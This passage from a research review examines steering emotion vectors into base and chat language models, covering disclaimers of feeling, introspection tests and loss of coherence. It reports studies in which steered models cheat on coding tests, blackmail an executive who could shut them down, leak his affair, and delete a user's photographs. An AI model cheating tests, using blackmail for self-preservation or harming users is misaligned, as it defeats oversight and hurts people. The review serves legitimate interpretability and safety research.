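Steering against "calm" by the same amount led to much the same cheat, but in a very different tone. The model's output included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", a question in capitals about whether it was supposed to cheat, and a cheer when the tests passed. The model cheated in every run of this task, as it did under "desperate". The visible signs of emotion generally grew with the steering strength.

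The composed transcript is weak evidence that post-training taught Sonnet 4.5 to hide distress, because it is a single example and the same vector at the same strength made the model's writing sound clearly desperate in another test. In that test, the model was reading a company's emails and learned that an executive who could shut it down was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72 percent of trials with the "desperate" vector at strength 0.05, and its reasoning became more and more frantic. Notes on a programming task may just contain little emotion, and the base model might write them with as little.

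Steering may also affect behavior less in other models. *Gemotions*, an informal replication using the chat version of Gemma 4 31B and its own vectors, reports blackmail in 86 percent of trials without steering, 89 percent with "desperate" and 82 percent with "calm". Each condition had 100 trials, so differences this small could be due to chance, and the high rate without steering left little room for an increase.

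The base-to-chat experiment should therefore score the chat model's behavior as well as its tone. Suppose a base-derived "desperate" vector made the model cheat far more often than random vectors of the same length did, while its text stayed composed. The cheating would show that the model still responds to the direction, which would be strong evidence against erasure, but a score based only on tone would count the vector as a failure.

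### Induced and restored expression

In all these studies, researchers induced emotion in a chat model. To say that steering *restored* emotion is a stronger claim, because it implies that the base model expressed more of it and that post-training took some away. With readers' ratings of sadness for the same prompts, the share restored is

$$R=\frac{\text{steered chat model}-\text{unsteered chat model}}{\text{unsteered base model}-\text{unsteered chat model}}$$

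If readers rate the sadness of responses to bad news at an average of 3.0 for the base model, 1.5 for the chat model and 2.7 for the steered chat model, then *R* is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, and the vector has restored most of the lost sadness. If the base model also scored 1.5, the denominator would be zero. No sadness would have been lost, and any sadness added by steering would be new. Because stronger steering can make *R* almost arbitrarily large, the researcher has to fix the strength in advance, using the base model.

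On neutral tasks, the denominator will usually be close to zero. A base model continuing a guide to descaling a kettle is no more likely to sound sad than a chat model. If the steered chat model fills its descaling instructions with sorrowful words, the vector is clearly affecting the output, but there is no evidence that post-training had been suppressing those words.

Emotional words are also easy to produce. A vector that only raises the scores of words like "grief" and "lonely" will make a classifier rate the text as more emotional, even if the model plans its answer exactly as before. When Dong and colleagues asked a steered model when the store closes, it gave the same closing time as it had without steering, then invented a customer who was relieved to hear it. The steered reply contains more emotion than the original, but the invented customer expresses nearly all of it.

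A fairer test would use prompts on which the base model writes more sadly than the chat model. The researcher could delete the emotion words from the steered replies and ask new readers to rate how sad the remaining text is. If the sadness disappears, the vector mostly supplied vocabulary. If readers still find it in the details and the characters' actions, steering also changed what the model wrote about. Replies steered with the null vectors built from token embeddings should lose their sadness once the emotion words are deleted, so they would be a good control.

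Restored sadness should also vary with the situation roughly as it does in the base model. It should be strong after a death, faint after a missed bus, and absent when the topic is neutral, such as a kettle. If the steered chat model expresses as much sadness in all three cases, a fixed boost to sad words, regardless of context, would explain the result just as well.

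## Disclaimers and statements about the model's own feelings

A steered chat model can describe a house in mournful terms and then state that it has no feelings. This can happen because the same steering changes some word choices far more easily than others.

If one token scores *d* points higher than another, it is $e^d$ times as likely. Suppose that "quiet" leads "empty" by 1 point in the description of the house. Suppose also that the usual disclaimer leads "I feel sad" by 6 points after a question about the model's feelings, if we treat each phrase as a single token. A sadness vector that adds 3 points to the sadder option in both places puts "empty" 2 points ahead, which makes it about 7 times as likely as "quiet". The disclaimer's lead falls to 3 points, so it goes from about 400 times as likely as "I feel sad" to about 20 times as likely.

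Post-training can make disclaimers more likely than claims of feeling when a model answers questions about itself, without changing how it describes a house. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tracked self-descriptions through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues made it normal for the model to speak of itself as an AI. Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, then suppressed the remaining claims of an inner life. The ability to write a sad paragraph comes mostly from pretraining, which uses far more text.

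### One question, four replies

Suppose a user has spent the evening editing letters to a dead father with the model's help, then asks the model how it is feeling. These invented replies show how tone and self-description can vary separately.

| Reply | Emotional tone | First-person claim | Disclaimer | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The last letter stops halfway down the page. I have no feelings about it myself." | Sad, −2 | No | Yes | 5 |
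| "I feel sad. There was so much he never got to read." | Sad, −2 | Yes | No | 5 |
| "I don't have feelings. The third letter still needs a date." | Neutral, 0 | No | Yes | 5 |
| "His handwriting gets smaller every year. By the end you can hardly read it." | Sad, −2 | No | No | 5 |

A researcher would record one success by counting only first-person claims, but three by counting only tone. The last reply avoids the question, so it is evidence about tone but not about what the model would say about itself.

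The researcher should also report how often replies that express the emotion also contain a disclaimer. If half of the replies sound sad and half contain a disclaimer, these could be the same replies or have none in common. If they are the same replies, the vector changes the tone without removing the disclaimer. If there is no overlap, the disclaimer seems to come with a flat tone, and the model may be switching between two kinds of answer.

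### Where disclaimers come from

Šekrst counted phrases about a model's own feelings in two pretraining corpora and two post-training mixtures of example dialogues. The standard denial of feelings was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the dialogues, even though OLMo 2 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens in pretraining and only about 0.6 billion tokens of dialogue. Someone selected those dialogues, so the denials reflect a decision about how the assistant should talk.

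The habit also depends on the chat template. Without it, the post-trained models mostly went back to describing themselves as a base model would, and the template had a larger effect than any rewording of the question that Šekrst tried. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a large assistant with far more post-training may keep its self-description without the template.

Other evidence suggests that disclaimers vary with context. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, tested 115 models in three-turn conversations. Models that denied having preferences in the first turn were more likely to deny having experiences in the third, while those that chose to write about consciousness in the second were less likely to. Models can also be trained to express feelings and intentions, as Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026) did with reinforcement learning in *When AI Says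 It Feels*, though their models became worse at answering questions truthfully.

In its reply about retirement, the base version of Sonnet 4.5 denied having desires or fears, which is a counterexample to the view that disclaimers come only from post-training. The post-trained version expressed unease, but only on the condition that it has anything like continuous experience. The scoring sheet therefore needs a separate mark for conditional claims. Otherwise, one judge would count the reply as a claim and another as a disclaimer.

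A base model trained on recent text may have learned to deny having feelings from conversations with earlier assistants. This is possible even though the phrase is rare in pretraining text. Suppose one document in a million is a conversation with an AI assistant, and the assistant denies having feelings in 80 percent of the conversations where someone asks. The denial is then extremely rare overall, but a base model that recognises the format should still produce it about 80 percent of the time when asked.

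Comparing Pythia with OLMo 2 is one way to examine this explanation. Pythia's training corpus dates from before assistant transcripts were common, while OLMo 2's pretraining text includes some. If the disclaimers come from transcripts, OLMo 2's base model should disclaim more often than Pythia when a prompt has the form of a conversation with an assistant. The two families also differ in other ways, so training one base model twice, with and without the transcripts, would be a better test. Both versions of the training data would still include stories about robots and essays about machine consciousness, and a base model could have learned denials from those too.

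In the base-to-chat experiment, the researcher therefore has to count disclaimers in the base model before attributing any in the chat model to post-training.

### Asking models about injected pain

Ferrara ran the most thorough test of whether a steered chat model will name an added emotion. The main vector represented pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had developed the method for finding it, which subtracts the model's average activations on matched sentences without pain from its average activations on sentences describing pain. The vectors came from chat models, and Ferrara added them to the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. Ferrara also tested the two Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that other researchers had trained to remove the usual denial of feelings, for a total of five configurations.

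Each model worked through neutral tasks (120 in the main test) with the vector active on every token of the task and its answer. Ferrara then asked the model in a new turn what, if anything, had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, and nothing.

In the main test, the vector was off while the model answered this question, but the model could still draw on the earlier tokens, which Ferrara processed again with the vector on. The smaller models named pain in only one of 36 combinations of configuration, wording and strength. In that combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when it saw only its altered text and no vector was applied. The 32B model, with and without its adapter, named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

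A model might answer differently while the vector is still acting on it, so Ferrara also kept the vector on through the question and the reply. At a strength of about 0.6, the models named pain in at most 1.9 percent of replies. Llama said in 94 percent of its replies that nothing had changed, and the unmodified 32B model said so every time. At 1.5, the models often stopped answering the question and wrote as though they felt the emotion. Qwen2.5 7B, asked how it felt, wrote that it was "so damned worthless, alone". Between 65 and 100 percent of the replies at this strength gave no usable option, so Ferrara had another model classify those replies.

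When the models failed to report pain, their activations still contained the information needed to identify it. A simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with at least 98 percent accuracy using the activations just before the reply. Ferrara also trained an adapter to name the condition from transcripts with identical wording, and in the smaller models it was right on every new task. However, adapters trained on some emotions mostly failed when tested on others. Qwen's adapter reported every case of sadness as pain, the closest state it had learned. The training may therefore have taught the models to report particular vectors rather than uncovered a suppressed general ability.

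Removing the trained denial didn't bring out reports of pain either. Under one wording, the adapter made Qwen2.5 7B report a pattern with no emotional character in 90 to 96 percent of trials. It gave this answer just as often when Ferrara had added no vector. Someone who looked only at the steered trials could have mistaken the new answer for a report that the denial had been suppressing.

The label "pain" may have lowered the scores. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain vector produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and no word for physical pain appeared in any of the 160 completions across the vectors and strengths tested. At strength 1.5, a judge classified 69 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's replies under the pain vector as sadness. Researchers testing a base-derived vector should therefore check which words it produces in the base model and include those among the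 options.

### Describing oneself and judging another's text

In Ferrara's text-only trials, models named pain far more often when asked about a passage by someone else than when asked about their own state. At strength 1.5, a model that saw its own altered answer, with the vector off, named pain as its own state in 5 of 1,800 trials. When an unsteered model read the pain-steered answers as someone else's writing, it named pain in 15 to 79 percent of trials, depending on the configuration.

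This gap may reflect suppression specific to the self, or it may arise because one question is about the tone of a passage and the other is about the model's internal state. A person can recognise that a sentence in an old email is gloomy without concluding that they feel gloomy now. To separate these explanations, the researcher could also ask about the tone of the model's own last reply. If the model calls the reply sad but denies feeling sad, it is distinguishing between text and state. If it calls the same words sad in a stranger's passage but neutral in its own reply, something specific to the self is affecting its answers even when the question is only about tone.

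Ferrara's other comparison keeps the vector on in both cases. The steered model either describes its own state or judges the tone of a neutral passage that it takes to be someone else's. These are some of the results, as percentages of replies that named the injected emotion at strength 1.5:

| Model | Injected emotion | About itself | About the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pain | 37.8 | 38.3 |
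| Qwen2.5 7B | Pain | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fear | 37.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Sadness | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Fear | 15.8 | 0 |

The steering that produced Llama's figure of 37.8 percent also made it find pain in a neutral passage just as often. The vector was therefore affecting whatever the model wrote, and the figure alone doesn't show that Llama successfully reported pain. Ferrara included this comparison to check whether a model names an emotion in itself more often than this general effect would explain. Across the 20 combinations for sadness and fear, the model did so more often in six and less often in two, both for sadness.

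Like the paired prompts about the model and Maya, this comparison can isolate suppression because only the subject changes. If a sadness vector changes the chat model's judgement of the passage but not its description of itself, the obstacle is specific to self-description. If neither answer changes, the vector may be too weak.

To find out whether post-training caused the difference, the researcher needs the same pair of questions in the base model. With *p* as the percentage of replies that name the emotion, the effect is

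$$S=(p_{\text{self}}-p_{\text{other}})_{\text{base}}-(p_{\text{self}}-p_{\text{other}})_{\text{chat}}$$

Suppose the steered base model names sadness in 60 percent of first-person replies and 50 percent of judgements about the passage, while the chat model does so in 10 and 45 percent. The differences are 10 and −35 points, so *S* is 10 − (−35), or 45 percentage points. If both figures were instead lower in the chat model by the same amount, *S* would be zero, because post-training would have lowered emotional answers in general. Ferrara tested only chat models, so there are no published figures for the base model.

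Šekrst points out that a base model's "I" need not refer to the model, since the model may be continuing the words of any narrator. Giving both models the same assistant format makes the comparison fairer, but *S* still measures a change in what the assistant's lines contain, and it would be a mistake to treat the base model's lines as the honest version.

### Strengthening the denial before steering

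Kalfus (2026), in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, studied the disclaimer by first making models more certain that they have no emotions. Kalfus gave Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6 a 975-word argument that language models cannot feel, and each agreed. In a second version, Kalfus trained the conviction into Qwen's weights by fine-tuning it on 1,200 answers it had written with the argument in context. As a control, Kalfus fine-tuned Qwen in the same way on an argument that it cannot count letters.

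The model then processed an answer to an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, while Kalfus added an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing. Kalfus had written the answer in advance, so its words were identical in every condition and could not reveal the emotion. Kalfus then asked the model whether it had felt anything. The vectors were made with the method of Sofroniew and colleagues, presumably from the chat models themselves.

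If an emotion vector still changes the reply after the model has accepted the argument, the disclaimer depends on the model's activations and is not a fixed response. Kalfus says the preliminary results perhaps show internal effects of emotional introspection, but are not evidence for or against consciousness. Even this modest interpretation needs one more control, because the tokens of the later question can still draw on the steered tokens before them. An emotional reply could therefore come from the same general effect on tone that Ferrara measured in Llama. Asking the model about a stranger's neutral passage at that point would test for this effect.

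The wording of the question can matter as much as the vector. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues added concepts to the earlier context of a Qwen 32B model and asked whether it had detected anything. Its answer was no, although its activations contained signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection could work, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The experiment did not use emotion vectors, but a model that answers "no" when asked about one could have similar signs of detection in its activations.

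Shiller (2026) is more sceptical after rerunning a year's worth of such experiments on many models for the review *LLM Introspection*. Shiller concludes that the results are messy and that other factors, including denials tied to a model's identity as an AI, explain much of what looks like introspection or its absence.

### Large differences between emotions

A multiple-choice test in Qwen2.5 suggests that results for one emotion may not carry over to others. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models to report their current state by choosing one of six emotions or "neutral". They used ten wordings, shuffled the options, and steered each model one layer at a time with vectors taken from that same model. A layer counted as a success if steering it made the intended label the most probable. The table gives the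 number of successful layers out of 88 across the series, and the strengths are multipliers rather than fractions of the residual stream.

| Emotion | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 20 | Strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 15 | 23 | 29 |
| Happiness | 3 | 24 | 29 | 19 |
| Sadness | 0 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Fear | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Disgust | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

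Under the strongest steering, anger succeeded at 29 layers and fear at only 4. But anger already succeeded at 20 layers at the lowest strength, where steering should barely change the answer. "Anger" may have been near the top of the list before any steering, and so needed only a small increase in probability. The gap is therefore not enough to show that training suppressed reports of fear more than reports of anger. Measuring how far each label's probability rises from its unsteered level would account for differences in starting probability.

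The results also don't fit well with the idea that these models have a single rule against claiming feelings, since such a rule should suppress anger about as much as fear. But Lin and colleagues designed the test to check that their steering worked, and it has no questions about anyone else's emotions, so a vector that simply made the word "anger" more likely in any context would also pass.

### Telling a trained denial from an ordinary answer

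If a sadness vector taken from a base model makes a chat model's prose sad, but the model still says at that steering strength that it has no feelings, it isn't necessarily concealing sadness. A model that can't observe its own activations might say "nothing has changed" because that is a plausible answer about an AI.

There is little sign that models represent their denials of consciousness as false. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models more than a hundred questions about consciousness and trained classifiers to detect what the models treat as true. The models attributed consciousness to humans and denied it of themselves, and the classifiers found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. A model can represent a denial as correct even if it learned that denial in training.

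Šekrst treats a self-report as evidence only if it is about the machine that produces it and the state it describes is one of its causes. A trained denial of feelings fails the second condition, as does a trained claim to have them. Steering helps test this condition because the researcher changes the state and sees whether the report changes with it. But a report that changes with the vector could still depend on cues in the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models which seemed to detect tampering with their activations could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input.

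The most important comparison for deciding whether a disclaimer is a trained denial is with the steered base model, given the same question in the same format. If the base model disclaims as often as the chat model, post-training is probably not the source. If only the chat model disclaims, and does so much less without its chat template, the disclaimer is more likely a learned habit of the assistant character.

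Researchers can also use a control vector for a non-emotional concept, such as the ocean. If a model denies noticing both the ocean and sadness, it probably has a general tendency to answer "nothing". Ferrara cites work by Macar and colleagues that traces such a default "no" to preference optimisation, so it would come from post-training but not from a rule about feelings. If the model reports the ocean, the researcher also needs the text-only control, because Llama chose the right topic in 88 to 97 percent of Ferrara's two-way choices and did equally well from its altered text alone.

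A more direct method is to weaken the denial and see what replaces it. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes a vector for this purpose, computed by subtracting the average activation on texts that deny the model's consciousness from the average on texts that affirm it. The researcher could add this vector alone, then with the sadness vector, and then with a joy vector. If the model claims sadness in all three conditions, the consciousness vector has only supplied a new stock answer, as the adapter did in Qwen. If the claims change from sadness to joy with the emotion vector, and change more than the model's judgements of a stranger's passage do, the denial was probably preventing the emotion vector from affecting the model's self-description.

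Even then, a model's statements about its feelings may not reliably predict its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering while models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they made risky choices, and found that largely separate directions changed the answers and the choices. Ferrara found a similar separation between statements and behaviour with pain. Given one button that deleted a user's photographs and another that switched on a desk lamp, the 32B model without its adapter deleted the photographs in 80 percent of trials with steering and in none without it. In a related test, where the harmless button did nothing, the model made a harmful choice in 373 trials under the pain vector and named pain after none of them.

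## Loss of coherence under steering

As steering gets stronger, it becomes common for a chat model to answer questions about its feelings with a string of repeated words. Such a reply neither claims nor denies a feeling, but readers can easily mistake it for emotion if many of the words are sad, or for resistance if it contains part of a refusal.

The likely cause is that the later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and a large push moves the residual stream away from them. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, adding it at a strength of 0.05 turns the stream by about 3 degrees. A strength of 0.5 turns it by 27 degrees, and 1.5 by 56. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its account on this idea, assuming that the activations a model handles well lie in or near a small region and that a larger push in a straight line takes them further from it.

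Some damage at high strength is to be expected in any model, because adding an emotion vector pushes activations in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers some support for this from small reasoning tasks, such as working out which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line gave outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along a curve fitted to the model's own activations kept them much closer. Nobody has shown the same for emotions.

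### What broken text looks like

The best catalogue of how steered text loses coherence comes from an art installation. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B continue a Joseph Conrad novella about a ship in a storm, feeding its output back to it for hundreds or thousands of steps. They steered it between calm and storm with vectors computed from the same chat model, and the text failed in several ways.

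| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated word | "sailors splash sailors sailor splash sailors sailors" |
| Repeated phrase | "Soft breeze blows across the deck of the launch", over and over |
| Invented words | "clingeth tao wreckage loshnin ship" |
| Change of subject | The chief mate trudges through knee-deep snow |
| Assistant talk | An apology for earlier replies, or a refusal to help injure someone |

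A judge model flagged 65 percent of the passages as broken under ordinary steering and 50 percent with no steering. Much of the damage therefore came from the model reading its own output. Without correction, 82 percent of new passages were clean when the preceding ten were all clean, compared with 28 percent when the preceding ten were all broken. Short replies in new conversations avoid most of this problem.

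The assistant talk needs the most careful interpretation in a base-to-chat experiment. It appeared almost only under steering, although the instructions forbade it in every condition. The model refused to injure anyone, though nobody had asked it to. Wei and colleagues describe the model as resisting, but the refusal may simply be a phrase that a chat model produces when something disrupts its activations, much like "sailors". A refusal in the middle of damaged text is therefore poor evidence that post-training is suppressing an emotion.

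Automatic checks for breakdown mistake good text for broken text and broken text for good. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise broken passages, and when its only examples of good text were clean passages by the model, it labelled 70 percent of Conrad's own prose as broken. Unusual writing can look broken, which is a problem when testing whether a model still writes with feeling. In the most extreme settings, their judge model produced refusals instead of ratings. Leaving out these missing ratings would make the worst settings look better than they are, so they have to count as failures.

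Checks for loops can miss broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found settings where a standard detector reported no broken text, although vocabulary variety had dropped to about a third of normal. The detector looked for very short outputs, one word six times in a row, or a long run of one character, so it missed text that kept repeating whole phrases. A simple measure of variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total. "I ponder on the nature of thought. I ponder on the nature" has 12 words, 7 of them distinct, so it scores 0.58. Longer texts naturally score lower, so steered replies should be compared with unsteered replies of similar length to the same prompts.

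### Perplexity and Jeong's three regimes

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the scoring model gives token *t* the probability $p_t$, based on the tokens before it, then a text of *T* tokens has a perplexity of

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20, as if each token were drawn from 20 equally likely options. Word salad has high perplexity because hardly any token is predictable from the ones before it.

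Repetitive text has low perplexity, however bad it is. For example, a reply might consist of the word "contentment" written 20 times, with each counted as one token. The first might have a probability of 0.001, but once the pattern is clear, each further one might have a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is then about 1.6, which would be remarkably low for a sensible paragraph.

Jeong measured the perplexity of text from all nine small models at steering strengths of 0.005 and 0.05, and sorted the results into three regimes. "Surgical" steering changes the emotion and leaves the text coherent, "repetitive collapse" produces repetitive text, and "explosive" steering produces incoherent strings of words.

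| Model | Regime | Base model, perplexity from 0.005 to 0.05 | Base ratio | Chat model, perplexity from 0.005 to 0.05 | Chat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Surgical | 29.8 to 52.1 | 1.7 | Not tested | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | Surgical | 29.8 to 5.0 | 0.2 | 47.5 to 41.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Repetitive | 39.8 to 25.1 | 0.6 | 60.5 to 19.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosive | 14.9 to 1,869.8 | 125 | 28.7 to 1,252.9 | 44 |
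| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Explosive | 78.8 to 958.8 | 12 | 40.8 to 958.8 | 24 |

The ratio clearly identifies the explosive models but can't distinguish between the other two regimes. The base version of Gemma 2 has the lowest ratio in the table, and its fall from 29.8 to 5.0 is what one would expect from loops, yet Jeong calls this model surgical. Jeong also suggests that the slight fall in Gemma 2's chat version may mean that steering improved the text, but a little extra repetition would have the same effect. Settling either case requires reading the text or measuring its variety.

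The ratios are also a bad way to compare a base model with its chat version. The two Qwen models end at exactly the same perplexity, so the chat model's ratio is twice as high only because its perplexity was lower before steering. In Llama, the base model's ratio is almost three times the chat model's, partly because the base model started at about half the chat model's perplexity. Once perplexity passes 1,000, both versions are writing nonsense, so further differences in perplexity matter little.

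In all four pairs, the base and chat versions fall into the same regime. The way a model breaks down seems to depend more on its family than on whether it has had post-training, though with so few pairs the match could be chance.

### Chinese words and emoji

At steering strengths of 0.03 and above, both Qwen models produced some Chinese words in response to English prompts. The words fitted the emotion without naming it. When steering with the "desperate" vector, Jeong found a word for having searched for or found something. The "hostile" vector produced a word for invading, and the "happy" vector produced a phrase meaning "finally arrived". Jeong takes this as a sign that the vectors represent what an emotion is like and not just its name. That is possible, but the examples cover three emotions in one model family, and a vector that promotes related words in both languages would produce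 them too.

Scoring is harder when the output switches language. If the model that computes perplexity was trained mainly on English, it will assign high perplexity to even a well-formed Chinese sentence. The emotion classifier Jeong used was built for English, so it could miss an emotion in the Chinese text. A judge who reads both languages can mark the switch as a loss of coherence and still record the emotion.

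When steered with the "happy" vector, the chat version of Gemma 3 1B added emoji, while the base version did not. When steered against "calm", the chat version produced "hostous", apparently a blend of "hostile" and an adjective ending. The invented word is a sign of damage, but the emoji need not be, since Sonnet 4.5 ended a fluent reply with a yellow heart when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1. In the base-to-chat experiment, an emoji in a readable reply should therefore count as emotional tone.

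### Emotional text that makes less sense

Steering that makes a model's text more emotional often also makes it less coherent. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, PsySET, and uses it to compare steering by vectors, by instructions and by further training. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting added a vector of length 5, taken from a chat model, at layers 16 and 17. When asked about its own state, the steered model chose the intended emotion from a list 98.6 percent of the time. A judge model recognised the intended emotion in about 74 percent of its free-text answers.

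The measured loss of coherence under steering depends on the judge model. GPT-4o rated the unsteered text 4.7 out of 5 and the steered text 3.9. A smaller judge, gpt-oss-20B, rated them 4.4 and 2.5, and identified the emotion in 73.2 percent of answers. Comparing GPT-4o's unsteered score with gpt-oss-20B's steered score would exaggerate the loss.

Part of the loss may come from the emotion itself. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues prompted for intense emotion, with examples, instead of steering with a vector, the text scored only 3.0 for coherence with gpt-oss-20B as the judge and 4.3 with GPT-4o. It is therefore fairer to compare steered text with text from a chat model told to sound distraught than with the same model's calm explanations.

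At a length of 3, the vector had already brought the self-report score to 85.7 percent, with coherence at 4.6 on GPT-4o's scale. But the judge recognised the emotion in only half of the free-text answers. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B shows the trade-off over a wider range, with gpt-oss-20B as the judge and an unsteered coherence of 4.6:

| Vector length, layers 32 and 33 | Emotion recognised in free text | Intended emotion chosen from list | Coherence |
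|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.1% | 0% | 4.1 |
| 6 | 74.6% | 14.3% | 2.8 |
| 9 | 91.5% | 58.6% | 1.6 |

Choosing the length by recognition score alone would give 9, where the text makes little sense. In another test on the 8B model, with a vector at every layer, the answers had an average coherence of 1.2, yet the judge still recognised the intended emotion in 70 percent of them. Text can still contain emotional words when its sentences no longer make sense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat such severe damage as a failure of the method rather than an effect of the emotion, and set a minimum text quality for their main results.

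Smaller lapses in coherence can also cause scoring errors. The 8B model was asked to continue a story in which Carlos notices Dana whispering. With a sadness vector of length 3.5, it wrote that this made him feel he was all alone. At length 5, the sentence became "made him feel like I'm all alone". A judge could easily count this as the model claiming to be lonely, but it is more likely a grammatical slip in a sentence about Carlos.

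### When the behaviour changes direction

Stronger steering can also change what a model does while its text stays readable. In the blackmail test, the effect of Sonnet 4.5's own "angry" vector peaked at a strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, the model sometimes told the whole company about the executive's affair, in a message that included "Let him BURN". Revealing the affair left the model with nothing to threaten him with. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that extreme anger probably disrupted the model's planning.

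Above a steering strength of 0.025, the model blackmailed less often, but its messages were angrier and its conduct was arguably more reckless. A researcher who counted only blackmail would see the vector's effect weaken and might wrongly suspect that the model was resisting it. The emotion in the text can also change, as when Ferrara's pain vector mostly made Qwen2.5 7B sound sad.

Steering in either direction can also reduce disclaimers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. In the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B, one feature was most active in text where the model disclaimed having feelings. Without steering, the model disclaimed in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about itself. Steering along the feature's direction by about a third of the length of the residual stream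 vector lowered this to 34.4 percent, and steering by the same amount in the opposite direction lowered it to 72.9 percent. Doubling the amount lowered the rates to 0 and 3.1 percent, respectively.

The smaller push along the feature often replaced the disclaimers with contemplative text that mentioned "introspection". Only 12 of the 96 answers avoided repeating phrases and kept a varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the disclaimers disappeared from text that was also deteriorating, so their absence is weak evidence that steering removed a restraint on the model's answers.

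Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Steering against a similar feature, by about a quarter of the residual stream's norm, lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2 to 61.1 percent, and the model began to write as "we". 88.9 percent of the answers were intact, so the steering changed how the model talked about itself without damaging most of the text. Neither vector represented an emotion, but researchers using a sadness vector from a base model also need to check that the answers are intact before concluding that the vector removed a disclaimer.

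### Telling breakdown from resistance

A low emotion score can mean that the steering was too weak or that it made the text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows both in Qwen3.5-27B, using vectors meant to make its answers harmful. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one met the study's criterion for misalignment. At strength 3, 63 answers were coherent, and at strength 5 only 4 were. A low number of harmful answers at strength 5 would not measure the model's resistance to giving them, because so few of its answers were coherent.

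In the base-to-chat experiment, a chat model that resisted steering would keep writing coherently, but without the emotion, or with a disclaimer or refusal attached. If the vector fit badly because it pointed partly away from the direction the chat model uses for sadness, the text would become less coherent before it became much sadder.

To separate them, the researcher adds the base-derived sadness vector, the chat-derived one, and several random ones to the chat model, all at the same length and layer. The researcher also adds the base-derived vector to the base model. In these invented results for one strength, the first figure in each cell is the share of replies that are coherent, and the second is the share of those that sound sad.

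| Explanation | Chat model, random | Chat model, chat-derived | Chat model, base-derived | Base model, base-derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push too large | 35%, 5% | 33%, 40% | 30%, 35% | 34%, 45% |
| Badly fitting vector | 92%, 4% | 90%, 65% | 35%, 10% | 91%, 63% |
| Possible resistance | 92%, 4% | 90%, 6% | 91%, 5% | 91%, 63% |

If even random vectors make the text incoherent, the steering strength is too high for this model and the researcher has to repeat the test at a lower one. If only the base-derived vector makes the text incoherent, and the chat-derived one produces coherent, sad text, the base-derived vector is a poor match for the chat model. If the text stays coherent under every vector and neither sadness vector makes it sad, although the base model responds normally, resistance is a serious possibility. Even then, post-training might have weakened the later layers' response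 to sadness without training the model to suppress it.

Random vectors also damage text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3 with 50 random directions, at about 0.6 times the residual stream's norm, and vocabulary variety fell to 65 percent of normal. A single meaningful feature reduced it by the same amount. Three features together distorted the stream nearly as much overall, but sometimes kept a recipe's layout while filling it with meaningless codes. The damage depends on a vector's direction as well as its size, so if a base-derived vector breaks text sooner than random vectors do, that doesn't necessarily mean the chat model is resisting it. Comparing the base-derived vector with the chat-derived one is more important than comparing it with random vectors.

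A researcher can also test directly for a bad fit by splitting the base-derived vector into a part that lies along the chat-derived vector and a part perpendicular to it, then adding each part alone. With a cosine of 0.3 between the two vectors and a strength of 0.4, the parts have lengths of 0.12 and 0.38. If the longer, perpendicular part makes the text incoherent by itself, the bad fit is enough to explain the loss of coherence. If the shorter part produces coherent text with faint sadness, the chat model still responds to its own direction for the emotion.

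Refusals and other assistant-style responses need the same controls. If random vectors of the same length make the chat model apologise or refuse as often as the sadness vector does, the response isn't specific to sadness. Apologies and refusals that appear only with the sadness vector, in otherwise coherent text, are much better evidence of a trained reaction to emotion.

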